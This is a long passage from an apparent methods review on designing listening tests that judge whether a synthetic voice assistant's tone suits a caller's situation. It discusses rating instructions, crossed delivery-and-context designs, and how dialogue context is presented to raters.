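Dall and colleagues tested how far instructions can change what raters mean by "natural". They played 120 sentences by two human speakers to 32 native speakers of English. Half of the sentences came from unscripted conversation, and the speakers read the other half aloud from text. The listeners were split into three groups. They all rated how natural each sentence was from 1 to 5, but two of the groups had a few extra words in their instructions.

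| Words added to the instruction | Read-aloud sentences | Conversational sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 4.23 | 1.25 |
| "if you were having a conversation" | 2.62 | 4.04 | 1.42 |
| "if somebody was reading aloud" | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.07 |

All of these recordings were of human speakers, yet with the ordinary instruction the read-aloud sentences averaged just below the middle of the scale. Adding five words to the instruction raised their average by about 0.7 points and almost closed the gap between the two columns. Each group had only 10 or 11 raters, and one group may have been more generous than another, but that would raise both columns together and so doesn't explain why the gap almost disappeared.

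The read and conversational sentences also had different words, so a further experiment with 30 new raters compared the two styles using the same words. A speaker reread her own conversational sentences from a transcript a few days after first saying them. Raters now preferred the original conversational recordings under every instruction, including the one about reading aloud (4.07 to 3.36). The averages suggest that the instructions mainly affected the reread versions, which ranged from 2.79 to 3.36, while the originals stayed between 4.07 and 4.29. The paper's text attributes the significant change to the originals, but it probably swaps the two.

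The same raters also judged sentences on paper and imagined hearing them. Those told to imagine a conversation preferred transcribed speech to text from novels and news (3.81 to 2.73), while those told to imagine reading aloud preferred the written text (3.76 to 3.07). The words therefore probably caused much of the effect in the original experiment. In any test of delivery, raters can believe that they are judging a voice when they are partly judging what it says.

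Researchers have sometimes given raters nearly opposite instructions for judging naturalness. Dall and colleagues quote the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, which told raters to ignore grammar and content and judge "just how it sounds", and another study that explained naturalness as whether it was "likely that a person would have said it this way". The bright reply easily passes under the Blizzard instruction but might fail under the other if raters know what the caller said.

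In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) looked at how authors describe their MOS tests in 133 papers from Interspeech and the Speech Synthesis Workshop. In 50.4% of the papers, the authors said they measured naturalness, and in 22.6% they said quality. In another 22 papers (16.5%), it was unclear what raters had judged. Most authors didn't report the scale labels, the size of the steps or the instructions.

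Kirkland and colleagues ran listening tests on the same recordings with different instructions and different scale steps, and found that both changes altered the scores of some systems. Such uneven shifts can change which system scores highest, whereas a shift that affected every system equally would do little harm within one test.

Seebauer, Kuhlmann and colleagues, in *Discerning Dimensions of Quality for State of the Art Synthetic Speech* (2023), note that the question's wording matters whether or not raters have context, and cite O'Mahony and colleagues among others. So a tester who plays the caller's sentence also has to replace the old question about naturalness with one about fit.

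Wang and Székely (2024) asked raters both "How natural does the speech sample sound?" and "How suitable does the speech sample sound in the context?" Asking both about the same recordings lets the tester check whether the second question adds anything. If the systems rank in the same order on both questions, with similar gaps, raters may have treated "suitable" as another word for "natural", or the more natural systems may also have been more suitable. If the order changes, the questions are measuring at least partly different things.

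The wording of the suitability question could still be more precise. "Speech sample" includes the words and the audio quality as well as the delivery, and "the context" could mean the previous sentence, the whole conversation or the phone call setting. If listeners rated a sample as unsuitable, the developer would therefore be unsure what to fix.

Edlund, Le Maguer and colleagues go further than adding a question. In *Task and Situation-Aware Evaluation of Speech and Speech Synthesis*, the report of the Dagstuhl seminar that also produced Cooper and colleagues' guide, they claim that synthetic speech is now so human-like that evaluating it "as a separate entity is no longer meaningful". That seems too strong, since isolated tests still detect gross faults, but it does fit the top systems in the Blizzard results, for which another isolated naturalness score would add little.

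### What to report

Cooper and colleagues list the minimum a paper should report about a listening test: the number of listeners, recordings per system and ratings per recording, the statistical test, the question, and the range and steps of the scale. They also want authors to cite the protocol they followed and explain any changes. For a test of appropriateness, the paper should also give the label on each scale point and exactly what raters heard or read before the reply.

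A paper can describe its listening test in a few sentences. It could report that three systems produced 40 replies each and that 36 native English speakers each rated 40 of the 120 replies, which gave 12 ratings per reply (36 × 40 / 120). It could then quote the question and labels in full, state that raters chose whole points from 1 to 5, and name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as the method for comparing systems. With that description and the recordings, a reader could repeat the test.

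The guide also recommends watching for differences in volume between systems, because louder or quieter speech can affect naturalness ratings. But loudness is also part of the delivery, and setting every recording to the same level may remove the quietness that made a condolence suitable. It is safer to match the systems' average levels over the whole test and keep the differences in level between each system's replies.

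If two systems use different voices, raters may favour the one whose voice they like, regardless of its delivery. A tester comparing how systems adapt their tone should give both the same voice, or say clearly that she couldn't.

### A question to use

For the bereaved caller, the instructions could be: "You will hear a caller and then an assistant's reply. Judge how the assistant speaks, not the words it uses. More than one way of speaking may be suitable." After each reply, raters answer this question:

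**How well does the assistant's way of speaking suit what the caller has just said?**

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| 5 | Very well: I would not change how the assistant speaks |
| 4 | Well: something is slightly off |
| 3 | Partly: some of it suits the moment and some does not |
| 2 | Badly: most of it does not suit the moment |
| 1 | Not at all: this is the wrong way to speak here |

"Way of speaking" directs raters to the delivery, and "what the caller has just said" is more specific than "the context". If the reply depends on something from several turns earlier, "the conversation so far" would be better. The question leaves out "natural". It also leaves out "empathetic" and "sad" because they would hint at the answer the tester wants. A separate "I can't tell" button stops raters from using 3 to mean they don't know.

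Raters can't completely ignore the words or the audio, even when told to, so the test should include a follow-up question about what went wrong. In a study by Seebauer and colleagues that supports this, 40 people described recordings from eight TTS systems in their own words. They used terms such as "robotic", "clear", "rushed", "reassuring" and "rude", although the systems were only reading from a standard story. Five other people sorted the terms into groups, which the researchers combined and named audio quality, clarity, tempo, emotion, pleasantness, human-likeness and demographics (accent, for instance).

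The sorters often disagreed, and only a third of the terms survived a majority vote. Emotion was the group that stood apart least from the others. The follow-up therefore needs a few broad choices with examples, because raters may not reliably tell finer categories apart:

**What was the main problem with the reply, if any?**

- No problem
- The tone of voice (for example, too cheerful, too flat or too hurried)
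- The sound (for example, noise, glitches, a robotic voice or unclear words)
- The words (I would object to them however the assistant said them)
- Something else (please describe it)

The tester should ask this question after every reply. If it appears only after low scores, raters will soon learn that they can skip it by giving a 5. It should come after the rating, because seeing a list of possible faults first would encourage raters to look for them.

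The invented results below are for three replies to the same caller, with 20 raters each.

| Reply | Average | Tone | Sound | Words | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for telling me", in a bright voice | 1.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Thank you for telling me", in a gentle voice with a loud buzz | 2.9 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| "Is there anything else I can help you with today?", in a gentle voice | 2.3 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

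The follow-up answers suggest that only the bright reply failed because of its delivery, though the averages alone make all three look that way. The developer needs to remove the buzz from the second recording, and whoever writes the assistant's replies needs to change the third. She should still listen to the recordings before deciding, because people aren't always right about why something bothered them. The three raters who blamed the gentle voice when it said "Is there anything else I can help you with today?" may have been reacting to the cold wording.

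## Building test items that separate fit from sound quality

A follow-up question about what went wrong only works if raters know why they disliked a reply. Testers can also design items so that the scores separate fit from sound quality, but this takes more than a single rating in a single context. In *PromptTTSD* (2026), a paper on generating spoken dialogue from text descriptions, evaluators received the dialogue context and one synthetic recording of the next line, then rated from 1 to 5 how well its emotion, speaking rate and manner suited the context. A 3 in such a test could mean that the delivery was slightly wrong for the conversation, or that evaluators didn't much like the voice. Playing the same recording in another context, where it shouldn't fit, helps distinguish these explanations.

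### Two deliveries in two contexts

The tester records the same words in two deliveries and places each in two contexts. Suppose the assistant says "Thank you for telling me" once brightly and once softly. Some raters hear each version after a caller announces a pregnancy, and others hear it after a caller reports a death. The averages below are invented and use the five-point question about fit.

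| Delivery | After good news | After bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 4.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Soft | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The matched items, the bright reply to good news and the soft reply to bad news, average (4.3 + 4.2) / 2 = 4.25. The mismatched items average (1.9 + 3.4) / 2 = 2.65, so fit raises the average rating by 1.6 points.

Raters also scored the soft recording 0.7 points higher overall. This doesn't affect the 1.6-point difference between matched and mismatched items, because each recording appears once in each group. If the soft recording had a hiss that lowered its rating by half a point in both contexts, the matched average would fall to 4.0 and the mismatched average to 2.4, and the difference would still be 1.6. In a test with only the bereaved caller, the same hiss would have reduced the soft delivery's lead from 2.3 points to 1.8, and the tester would have underestimated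 how much tone mattered.

This only works if the fault lowers ratings by about the same amount in both contexts. A hiss might bother people more on a bereavement call, and a recording bad enough to get a 1 in every context can't score any lower for poor fit.

The four separate averages are also worth publishing. The bright recording's average drops by 2.4 points in the wrong context, while the soft one's drops by only 0.8, so a developer who could ship only one should choose the soft one.

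A rater who hears the same recording after news of a death and then after news of a pregnancy will probably guess what the test is about. To avoid this, the tester can write several sentences and split the raters into four groups. Each group hears every sentence once, in a different combination of delivery and context from the other groups, and every rater hears all four combinations over the whole test.

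### Can listeners match a delivery to a conversation?

The design assumes that context gives listeners a reason to prefer one delivery over another, since they may not have one otherwise. In *Speech intonation for TTS*, Latorre, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2014) changed how widely the pitch varied in several sentences and asked listeners to compare the versions. They then played a reference with the original intonation and asked which versions resembled it. Listeners could identify the unmodified versions once they had the reference, but had not always preferred them before hearing it.

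The listeners could hear the differences. Latorre and colleagues' explanation is that an isolated sentence has several valid intonations, and the choice among them may be highly personal. They conclude that tests without context or a reference may help show what users accept, but may not measure how well an intonation model performs. However, they supplied a reference recording rather than a conversation, so the study doesn't show that context would have settled the choice of intonation.

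*It's not what you said, it's how you said it* (Wallbridge, Bell and Lai, 2021) used recordings from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. The test was built from short replies, such as "yeah" or "really", that different speakers had made in the same words. Each question gave raters one turn from a call and four recordings of the same words, of which one was the true reply and three came from elsewhere in the collection. The 67 raters scored how likely each recording was to be the true reply, from 1 to 4.

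Raters would have been right 25% of the time by guessing. They were right about 35% of the time when they could read the preceding turn but not hear it, and about 42% of the time when they could hear it. They could therefore match a delivery to a conversation from the voice alone, but not very well.

The true reply isn't the only suitable one. A "yeah" from another call may fit just as well, but the test counts it as wrong. The wrong replies also usually came from other people, so raters who heard the preceding turn may have noticed the sound change. Testers can avoid that problem by using the same synthetic voice throughout. But swapping replies at random will still often produce pairs that aren't mismatched, so testers should choose contexts that call for clearly different deliveries.

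### What the gesture researchers learned

The GENEA challenges, which are shared evaluations of software that animates a virtual character's gestures to accompany recorded speech, had a similar problem. In 2020, the organisers told raters to ignore the quality of the movement and judge only how well it suited the speech. As a low benchmark, they included real human movement paired with unrelated speech. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) reports that this mismatched movement came second for appropriateness, ahead of every synthetic system.

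Raters apparently couldn't ignore how human the movement looked, and raters of speech may reward a pleasant voice in the same way.

Raters in the 2022 challenge watched pairs of videos with the same speech. Both videos had movement from the same source, but in one the movement belonged to different speech. Raters chose the video whose movement matched the speech better, or said the two were equal. In the full-body test, 247 people each judged 40 pairs. A separate study measured human-likeness using silent videos.

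| Source of the movement | Human-likeness (median, out of 100) | Preferred the matched video (ties split evenly) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 70 | 74.0% |
| Most human-like system | 71 | 57.1% |
| System with the best match to speech | 36 | 60.5% |

One gesture system moved as convincingly as a person but scored only slightly above the 50% chance level for matching its movement to the speech. Another matched at least as well despite looking much less human. Real human gestures reached only 74%, so a speech tester shouldn't expect human replies to score near 100%. *Reality Check* (2026) still describes many gesture systems as highly natural but only weakly suited to the speech.

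*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) added a test closer to the bereaved caller example. The organisers chose 29 moments when the other person was talking and the character was reacting. Each system generated the character's movement twice from the same speech by the character, once with the real conversation partner as input and once with a partner from a different conversation. Raters watched both versions alongside the real partner and said which suited the interaction better, on a scale from −2 to +2 where 0 meant no preference.

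The best system scored only 0.09. The system that had scored highest at matching the character's own speech (0.39) scored −0.09 here. A speech system could likewise put the stress and pauses in the right places for its own sentence without responding to the caller at all.

To test for this, a developer can have the system speak the same reply after the bad news and after the good news, then swap the two recordings to make the mismatched items. If the system doesn't adjust its tone to the caller's news, the recordings will be nearly identical and the difference between matched and mismatched items will be about 0. Such a system can still score fairly well, since an assistant that used the soft recording for every call in the invented table would average 3.8. Another assistant could change its tone in the right direction and still sound poor, averaging 2.7 for matched items and 1.5 for mismatched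 ones. A paper should therefore report the matched average as well as the difference.

Dialogue models that compose their own replies are harder to test this way, because they will usually choose different words for a death and a pregnancy. The tester can ask the model to say a given sentence, but it may then speak differently than it would on a real call. Or the tester can let the model choose its words and have another group rate transcripts of the same matched and mismatched items. If the ratings of matched and mismatched items differ no more for the recordings than for the transcripts, the words alone may explain the difference.

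### Sentences that leave the tone open

"I'm so sorry for your loss" doesn't work in a crossed design. It would be absurd after news of a pregnancy however it was spoken, so a low score there would not reflect the delivery. The text-only check from emotion tests will help find better sentences. For example, "Thank you for telling me" is a good candidate if twenty readers split 11 to 9 on whether the caller's news was good or bad.

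Woszczyk and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared voices in different roles. They used a language model to label how well each sentence suited each role, then hand-picked sentences that were less typical of the role they came from.

*Quantifying the perceptual value of lexical and non-lexical channels in speech* (Wallbridge, Bell and Lai, 2023) shows how much the words of a reply can matter. The study paired each of 120 excerpts from Switchboard with five plausible replies that differed in wording. Some people read the replies and others heard them. The words were judged not to settle the answer for 63 excerpts, because at most two of five readers scored the true reply above all the others. On these, accuracy was 8% for readers and 25% for listeners. On the other 57, listeners did worse than readers.

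Both changes are probably partly a statistical artefact. Wallbridge and colleagues sorted the excerpts by the readers' scores and then compared listeners with those same scores. With only five readers per excerpt, some excerpts will have landed in the low group by bad luck, and almost any new group of people would have done better on them. A tester who screens sentences this way should choose them with one group of readers and use a new group for any comparison. Selection doesn't as easily explain their finding that listeners agreed with one another more than readers did on both sets of excerpts.

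Real assistants say things like "I'm so sorry", so the tester can include a few such sentences, only after bad news, and record each with a suitable and an unsuitable delivery. The results, reported separately, show whether the voice suits words an assistant would use, but a difference between the two recordings' results could come from audio quality as well as tone.

### Choosing sensitive situations

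Ordinary requests are a weak test of tone, because many deliveries are acceptable when a caller asks for the opening hours. Fewer are acceptable on sensitive calls. The example items below each place one reply in two contexts.

| Situation | Sensitive caller | Contrasting caller | Reply to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | "My father died this morning." | "I'm having a baby." | "Thank you for telling me." |
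| Diagnosis | "The hospital says it's cancer." | "The hospital says I'm all clear." | "Did they tell you what happens next?" |
| Self-harm | "I've started hurting myself again." | "I've started swimming again." | "When did you start again?" |
| Complaint | "You charged me twice and nobody called back." | "You sent me a refund I wasn't expecting." | "Let me look at your account." |

The four sensitive callers don't all need the same tone. Someone who discloses self-harm probably needs a steady, unalarmed reply, and a mournful one might make them regret speaking. The hushed tone that suits a bereavement could sound evasive to a customer who has been charged twice. If the test included only bereavement and diagnosis, a system that hushed its voice at any bad news would pass easily.

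Contrasts can also be too easy. Almost anyone can tell that a death and a pregnancy need different voices, so the tester should add some closer pairs, such as a death and a change of address. Each item also has to make the caller's situation clear enough that raters imagine the same caller. A person who says "My father died" may be in shock, or may be calling months later to close an account, and raters who imagine different callers will give different scores. Whether to supply that information in text or in sound is a separate choice.

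Someone who takes such calls for a living should check the scripts, especially those about self-harm. Raters need a warning about the subject and a way to skip an item.

### Baselines, wrong replies and human replies

Comparing an expressive delivery of each sentence with a flat, neutral one shows whether expressiveness helped. If the flat delivery scored 3.0 after good news and 3.1 after bad news, the bright delivery in the invented table would be 1.3 points better than flat for the pregnant caller and 1.2 points worse for the bereaved one. A flat delivery can be hard to beat. In Woszczyk and colleagues' study, sentences with a wider pitch range tended to be less convincing in the role of an assistant (a correlation of −0.35), as did those with a more positive emotional tone (−0.32).

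Deliberately wrong items check whether raters are paying attention and whether the test can detect an obvious failure. *Beyond Naturalness*, for example, had a commercial synthesiser say "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" with the emotion setting "euphoric". Three professional linguists judged whether the emotional tone suited the words in a final set of 46 recordings. Their agreement was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement about stress on the wrong syllable was higher, at 0.82.

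If trained linguists disagree about some of these recordings, a tester shouldn't throw out a rater for missing one. The voice may also not match the setting, since asking for "euphoric" doesn't guarantee a euphoric voice. The tester should first play the recording on its own to a few people and confirm that they hear what she intended.

The dog sentence is also limited as a check on whether raters took in the dialogue context. Its words show that the news is sad, so a rater who skipped the context could still spot the mistake. The bright "Thank you for telling me" after a caller reports a death is a better check, because it sounds wrong only to raters who know what the caller said.

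It helps to record the unlabelled human replies with two or three actors rather than one. If one actor averages 4.5 and another 4.1, a system at 4.2 is within the human range. When reading other people's tests, it also helps to check where the "human" recordings came from. Woszczyk and colleagues used real speech as the reference for most sentences, but a synthetic voice for the assistant's sentences.

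All the versions need similar audio quality. Woszczyk and colleagues chose female voices with similar timbre for their five systems. When one system produces both deliveries, the main risk is editing. If the tester makes the soft version by lowering the pitch of the bright one, only the soft version will have been edited, and it may sound processed. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) cautions that changing one feature of prosody at a time can make speech less natural, because pitch, timing and loudness normally change together. It is safer to generate or record each delivery whole, then have a few people rate the naturalness of the recordings alone.

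Test items can be matched for audio quality without removing every roughness from the voice. Lameris and Ward (2025), in *Creakiness, Breathiness, and Nasality Contribute to the Perceived Suitability of Synthesized Speech*, treat these features as part of how speech conveys its purpose. A breathy "Thank you for telling me" may suit the bereaved caller partly because it is breathy, so a tester who removed the breathiness as noise would change the delivery.

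### Finding the word that went wrong

A reply can have the right general tone and still stress the wrong word. "Thank you for telling *me*" hints that the caller should have told someone else, or that she has kept it from everyone else. Raters may mark the reply down without being able to explain why, and an average score won't show where the problem is.

Gutierrez, Oplustil-Gallegos and Lai (2021), in *Location, Location*, had raters click on any word in the transcript whose intonation sounded wrong. The researchers tested three systems: Festival, which joins pieces of recorded speech, and the neural systems Ophelia and FastPitch. The material was 30 audiobook sentences and 60 answers to questions. Each question determined where the stress in its answer should fall. For example, after "Did Mary buy the cookies?", the answer "No, John bought the cookies" needs stress on "John". Raters read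 each question before hearing the answer.

| System | Audiobook sentences: naturalness | Audiobook sentences: intonation | Answers to questions: intonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 1.33 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Ophelia | 2.47 | 3.29 | 3.54 |
| FastPitch | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.38 |

FastPitch scored far higher than Ophelia on naturalness, but its lead shrank when raters were asked about intonation, and Ophelia scored slightly higher on the answers. The difference on the answers wasn't significant in the ratings, but it was in the clicks, where raters marked fewer words as wrong for Ophelia.

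The marked words also helped to explain the result. In one answer, raters marked "cupcakes" in FastPitch's version because FastPitch had stressed the word even though the question had already mentioned it. Neither system took the question into account. Gutierrez and colleagues think Ophelia's plainer reading style happened to suit more of the answers, while FastPitch's livelier intonation stressed words that didn't need it. An expressive system can lose points this way whenever the conversation makes clear which words should be stressed.

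Marking words roughly doubled the length of the test, from 8 minutes to 15. Raters also agreed poorly about which words were wrong, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.28. The marks are therefore better for deciding where to listen than for counting errors. They will help with a stray emphasis on "me", but much less with the bright reply to the bereaved caller, where the tone is wrong on every word.

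## Presenting the dialogue context to raters

The bright "Thank you for telling me" is wrong only because of what the caller said before it, so raters need to know what that was. The tester can present the caller's words as text or audio, include one turn or the whole call, and use an actor or another synthetic voice for the audio. The tester can also tell raters what the assistant is for. All of these choices can affect the scores. In one experiment at Google, the same synthetic speech scored about half a point higher on average, on a five-point scale, when raters heard the previous turn first, although the system that produced the speech had no information about that turn.

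### Whether to give context

Listening tests can support claims about gross faults without giving raters the dialogue context. In *Evaluation of AI-Based Text-to-Speech Generators*, Göring, Khalid and Neidhardt (2026) had 14 listeners rate isolated sentences from ten TTS systems for audio quality, clarity and naturalness. Tacotron 2, an older system, was in the bottom three on all three measures.

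Raters need context to judge appropriateness. Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* that someone who hears a sentence alone can imagine a context that suits it. A rater who hears only the bright reply may picture a caller with good news and give it a 5.

Playing the caller's turn prevents this, but it can change the scores for reasons that have little to do with fit. In the Google experiment, Clark and colleagues used 103 paragraphs of news and 113 conversations that pairs of speakers had read aloud. One model set the pitch, energy and timing of the synthetic speech, and a version of WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio, turned these into sound. The system processed each sentence separately, so its delivery would have been the same whatever came before.

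At least 35 people took part in each task, and each item received eight ratings from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. Raters judged naturalness when they heard an item alone and appropriateness when they heard or read something before it. The four synthetic voices averaged 3.8 to 4.0 when raters heard single turns of the conversations alone. The table shows how context changed the scores for synthetic speech. Its dialogue column covers the two voices that spoke second in their conversations, both of which scored 3.8 alone.

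| What came before the synthetic speech | Question | News sentences | Dialogue turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Naturalness | Baseline | 3.8 |
| The previous sentence or turn, in a synthetic voice | Appropriateness | Above baseline | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| The previous sentence or turn, in a human recording | Appropriateness | Below baseline | Below 4.3, but not below 3.8 |
| The previous sentence, as text | Appropriateness | Above baseline | Not tested |

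Human recordings of the dialogue turns scored 4.6 to 4.7, and hearing the previous turn made no significant difference to them.

A developer with these results could report an appropriateness score of 4.4 for a system that didn't use the conversation. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the system had adapted its speech to the conversation.

The question and the context both changed, so either could have caused the rise from 3.8. O'Mahony, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Affecting the Evaluation of Synthetic Speech in Context*, separated the two effects. They wrote pairs of sentences based on facts from Wikipedia and had one synthetic voice speak both sentences of each pair. After exclusions, 100 listeners remained in three groups. One group rated how natural the sentences sounded alone. The other two heard the sentences in pairs and rated only the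 later one. One of these groups judged how "natural" it sounded given the sentence before it, and the other judged how "appropriate" it sounded, with no other difference in their instructions.

| Question | Alone | In context |
|---|---|---|
| How natural? | 3.66 | 3.65 |
| How appropriate? | Not asked | 3.91 |

Context did not affect naturalness scores, but changing one word raised scores by about a quarter of a point. Scores rose roughly twice as much in the Google dialogues, where raters heard two speakers in conversation rather than one voice reading facts. The wording may therefore not explain the whole rise, but it is the best-supported explanation for part of it.

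Clark and colleagues also suggested that sentences from the middle of a paragraph sound odd alone, perhaps because the listener doesn't know what they refer to. O'Mahony and colleagues tested a version of this idea. After a sentence about naming storms, listeners heard either "the first one to receive a name" or "the first storm to receive a name", which makes sense without the earlier sentence. The two kinds of sentence scored 3.95 and 3.94 in context, and 3.63 and 3.64 alone. However, both versions followed sensibly from the sentence before, and the researchers acknowledge that listeners may have scored them higher for that reason.

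A third experiment included some sentences with deliberately bad prosody. In the storm sentence, for example, the voice put little stress on "first" but stressed the "and" in "two thousand and fifteen".

| Prosody | Alone (how natural?) | In context (how appropriate?) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| Deliberately bad | 3.33 | 3.86 |
| Difference | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Listeners rated the badly stressed sentences significantly lower than the ordinary ones both with and without context. But the difference was much smaller in context, where badly stressed sentences scored higher than ordinary ones did alone. This experiment again changed the question along with the context, so it can't show which of them made listeners more lenient.

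A tester can learn little about delivery from an average near 4 in context unless the same test included both a good and a bad delivery of the same words. O'Mahony and colleagues also propose trying instructions that direct listeners to the prosody. That is why the question suggested earlier is about the assistant's "way of speaking" and not about whether the reply is appropriate.

### Text or audio

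Written context doesn't require an actor, and raters can read a sentence faster than they can listen to it. It also seems to affect ratings in much the same direction as synthetic audio. Clark and colleagues' raters gave news sentences a higher average rating after reading the previous sentence than when they heard the sentences alone, though the average was higher still after a synthetic sentence.

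The text doesn't show how the caller sounded. A rater who reads "I got my results this morning" has to guess whether the caller is relieved or frightened. If half the raters imagine relief and half imagine fear, some will score the same soft reply high and others low, even though they would have agreed had they heard the caller. In the Switchboard experiment described earlier, people picked out the true reply more often when they could hear the preceding turn than when they could only read it.

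Audio context is better than written context whenever the caller's voice should influence the reply, even if the assistant receives only a transcript. The assistant can't tell from the transcript whether "I got my results this morning" was said with relief or fear, but the caller knows and will notice if the reply doesn't fit. Raters who only read the context would miss the mismatch.

Raters can read the dialogue context as text when the words make the situation clear and the test only needs to catch plainly inappropriate replies. For example, a bright reply to "My father died this morning" is wrong however the caller said it. To decide between a soft reply and a brisk, practical one, raters would want to hear whether the caller was crying or calmly working through a list of phone calls.

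Testers can play the context and the item together or separately. O'Mahony and colleagues joined them into one file with a 400-millisecond pause between them, whereas they report that Clark's raters clicked a separate button for each. A single file makes it harder to skip the context. In a conversation, though, the pause is part of the reply. An instant "Thank you for telling me" can sound as if nobody was listening, and a long silence may sound like shock or a bad connection. If the developer's claim includes timing, the tester should keep each system's own delay, and otherwise use the same delay for all of them.

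### How much of the conversation

For the news sentences, Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between one sentence of context and two. This doesn't show that one turn is always enough, because their system couldn't adjust its speech to the extra sentence, and an additional line of news rarely changes how the next line should sound.

On a phone call, the appropriate tone for a reply may depend on something said several turns earlier. For example, a caller says that her father has died, the assistant asks for his account number, she reads it out, and the assistant answers, "Thank you, I've found the account." A rater who has heard the whole exchange may reject a cheerful, efficient delivery that a rater who heard only the account number would accept.

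*Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) describes a test at Sesame in which raters received 90 seconds of the preceding conversation as both audio and text, the longest context in these studies. At that length, listening to the context alone takes over 22 minutes for 15 items (15 × 90 = 1,350 seconds) and an hour for 40. With 10 seconds of context per item, 40 items take less than seven minutes.

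A reasonable compromise is to start the audio at the latest turn that changes which deliveries would be suitable, and to summarise anything earlier in a line of text. For the account-number call, the audio would have to start with the news of the death. If the tester isn't sure where to start, she can give a few people the full call and a few others the short version. A clear difference in their ratings means the short version leaves out something important.

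Raters also need to know which part of the speech to judge, and that part should be short. In the news test, scores fell when raters judged two sentences after the context instead of one. Whole paragraphs of synthetic speech scored lower than the same sentences rated individually.

In *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (Kenter, 2019), a paragraph's score correlated at only 0.23 with the score of its worst sentence and 0.35 with that of its best. Kenter says he and his co-authors had expected a paragraph to be only as good as its worst sentence, which the data didn't support. A developer who wants to make a claim about whole calls will therefore need ratings of whole calls, because averaging the ratings of single replies could give a quite different result.

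### Whose voice the context is in

The drop after human-recorded context is easier to interpret than the rise after synthetic context, because raters answered the same question about the same synthetic speech and only the voice of the context changed. On the news sentences, the drop was large enough that synthetic speech scored lower than it did without context.

Clark and colleagues think that raters partly judge whether an item's quality matches that of its context. Synthetic speech sounds consistent after other synthetic speech, but listeners notice its shortcomings after a human recording. Kenter calls this an anchoring effect. It was weaker in the dialogues, perhaps because the human voice belonged to a different speaker. In the news test, raters heard a reader's real voice and then a synthetic version of it, so it was hard for them not to compare the two.

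O'Mahony and colleagues say that their experiment refutes this explanation. Their context and item were both synthetic, so the quality matched, yet naturalness ratings didn't rise. This is good evidence that matching quality doesn't make speech sound more natural, but weaker evidence that it doesn't affect appropriateness. O'Mahony and colleagues explain the human-context result in a similar way themselves, suggesting that listeners may find it inappropriate for a voice to switch from human to synthetic. Neither team asked listeners about naturalness with human-recorded context. Doing so would help to decide between the two accounts.

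Matching can't explain everything, because scores also rose after written context, which has no sound quality to match. Most likely, several things affect an appropriateness rating at once, including whether the words follow from the context, whether the two voices sound as if they belong together, and whether the delivery suits the moment. Testers of expressive speech usually care only about the delivery.

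Human recordings may also have changed how raters used the whole scale, since MOS depends on what else is in the test. In a talk summarised in Edlund and colleagues' Dagstuhl report, Cooper showed that the other items in a test can move a system's score by more than a point, and said that listeners tend to spread their ratings over the full range whatever they hear. This mechanism is a guess here, because Cooper was talking about items that listeners rated, and Clark's raters heard the human recordings only as context.

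For a phone assistant, the caller should still be a human recording, because real callers are human. Synthesising the caller would avoid the anchor, but it would raise the scores and make the test less like real calls. It is better to use the same recording of the caller with every system's reply, which keeps the anchor constant. For any mismatched items, the same actor should record both the good news and the bad news, so that the anchor is similar in both contexts.

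Earlier turns by the assistant are harder to handle. If the context contains a human agent's voice and the reply is synthetic, the assistant seems to change identity mid-call. If each system speaks its own earlier turns, raters of different systems hear different contexts, and a badly delivered greeting could affect the rating of a good condolence. Where possible, the tester should choose a moment that needs only the caller's turn as context. Otherwise she can show the assistant's earlier turns as text.

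### Telling raters what the speech is for

Framing is a description of the situation or use, such as "a phone line for patients", and doesn't have to include any of the conversation. In *Assessing the impact of contextual framing on subjective TTS quality*, Edlund, Tånnander and colleagues (2024) tested how framing affects ratings of four TTS voices. They varied the use (a domestic humanoid robot, a replacement for a child's voice, fiction audiobooks, and long texts full of information) and how they framed it. The voices' scores varied significantly with both.

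According to Göring and colleagues' summary of the study, the voices scored similarly high when raters had no framing. Both explicit and implicit framing tended to lower the median scores, plausibly because raters who know what a voice is for can think of ways in which it falls short. That would make framing useful for testing current systems, which often score close together at the top of the scale.

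Other work suggests that the intended use matters. *EmojiVoice* (2025) tested robot speech whose expression varied with emoji prompts. The variation improved how listeners perceived a long story, but listeners didn't prefer the expressive voice for an assistant. A story and an assistant's replies also have different words, so the use may not be the only reason for the different results. Seebauer (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Evaluation*, found that the application affected some aspects of quality in listening tests but not others.

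*Situating Speech Synthesis* (Lameris, Kirkland and colleagues, 2023) examined a question close to whether a description of the situation can replace dialogue. Raters judged how suitable two synthetic voices were for a robot that explains the rules of a game. Both voices imitated spontaneous speech, and one was specific to giving instructions. The researchers added either a description of the situation or the preceding sentence. Adding context changed the ratings, but the type of context had no significant effect.

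A game guide mostly does one kind of talking, so raters who know its job may already know nearly everything they would learn from the preceding sentence of dialogue. But "an assistant for bank customers" describes both a call about a death and a call about an unexpected refund, and only the caller's words distinguish them. Raters who see only this description can judge whether a voice suits the bank's phone line in general, but they also need the dialogue to judge how the assistant responds to distressed callers.

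The framing should also be factual. "A caring assistant for bereaved customers" reveals the tone the developer wanted, and raters may give a soft voice credit for matching the description. "A bank's automated phone assistant" avoids this problem. It also prepares raters for a synthetic voice, which might reduce how much they mark it down for following a human one, though none of these studies tested that.

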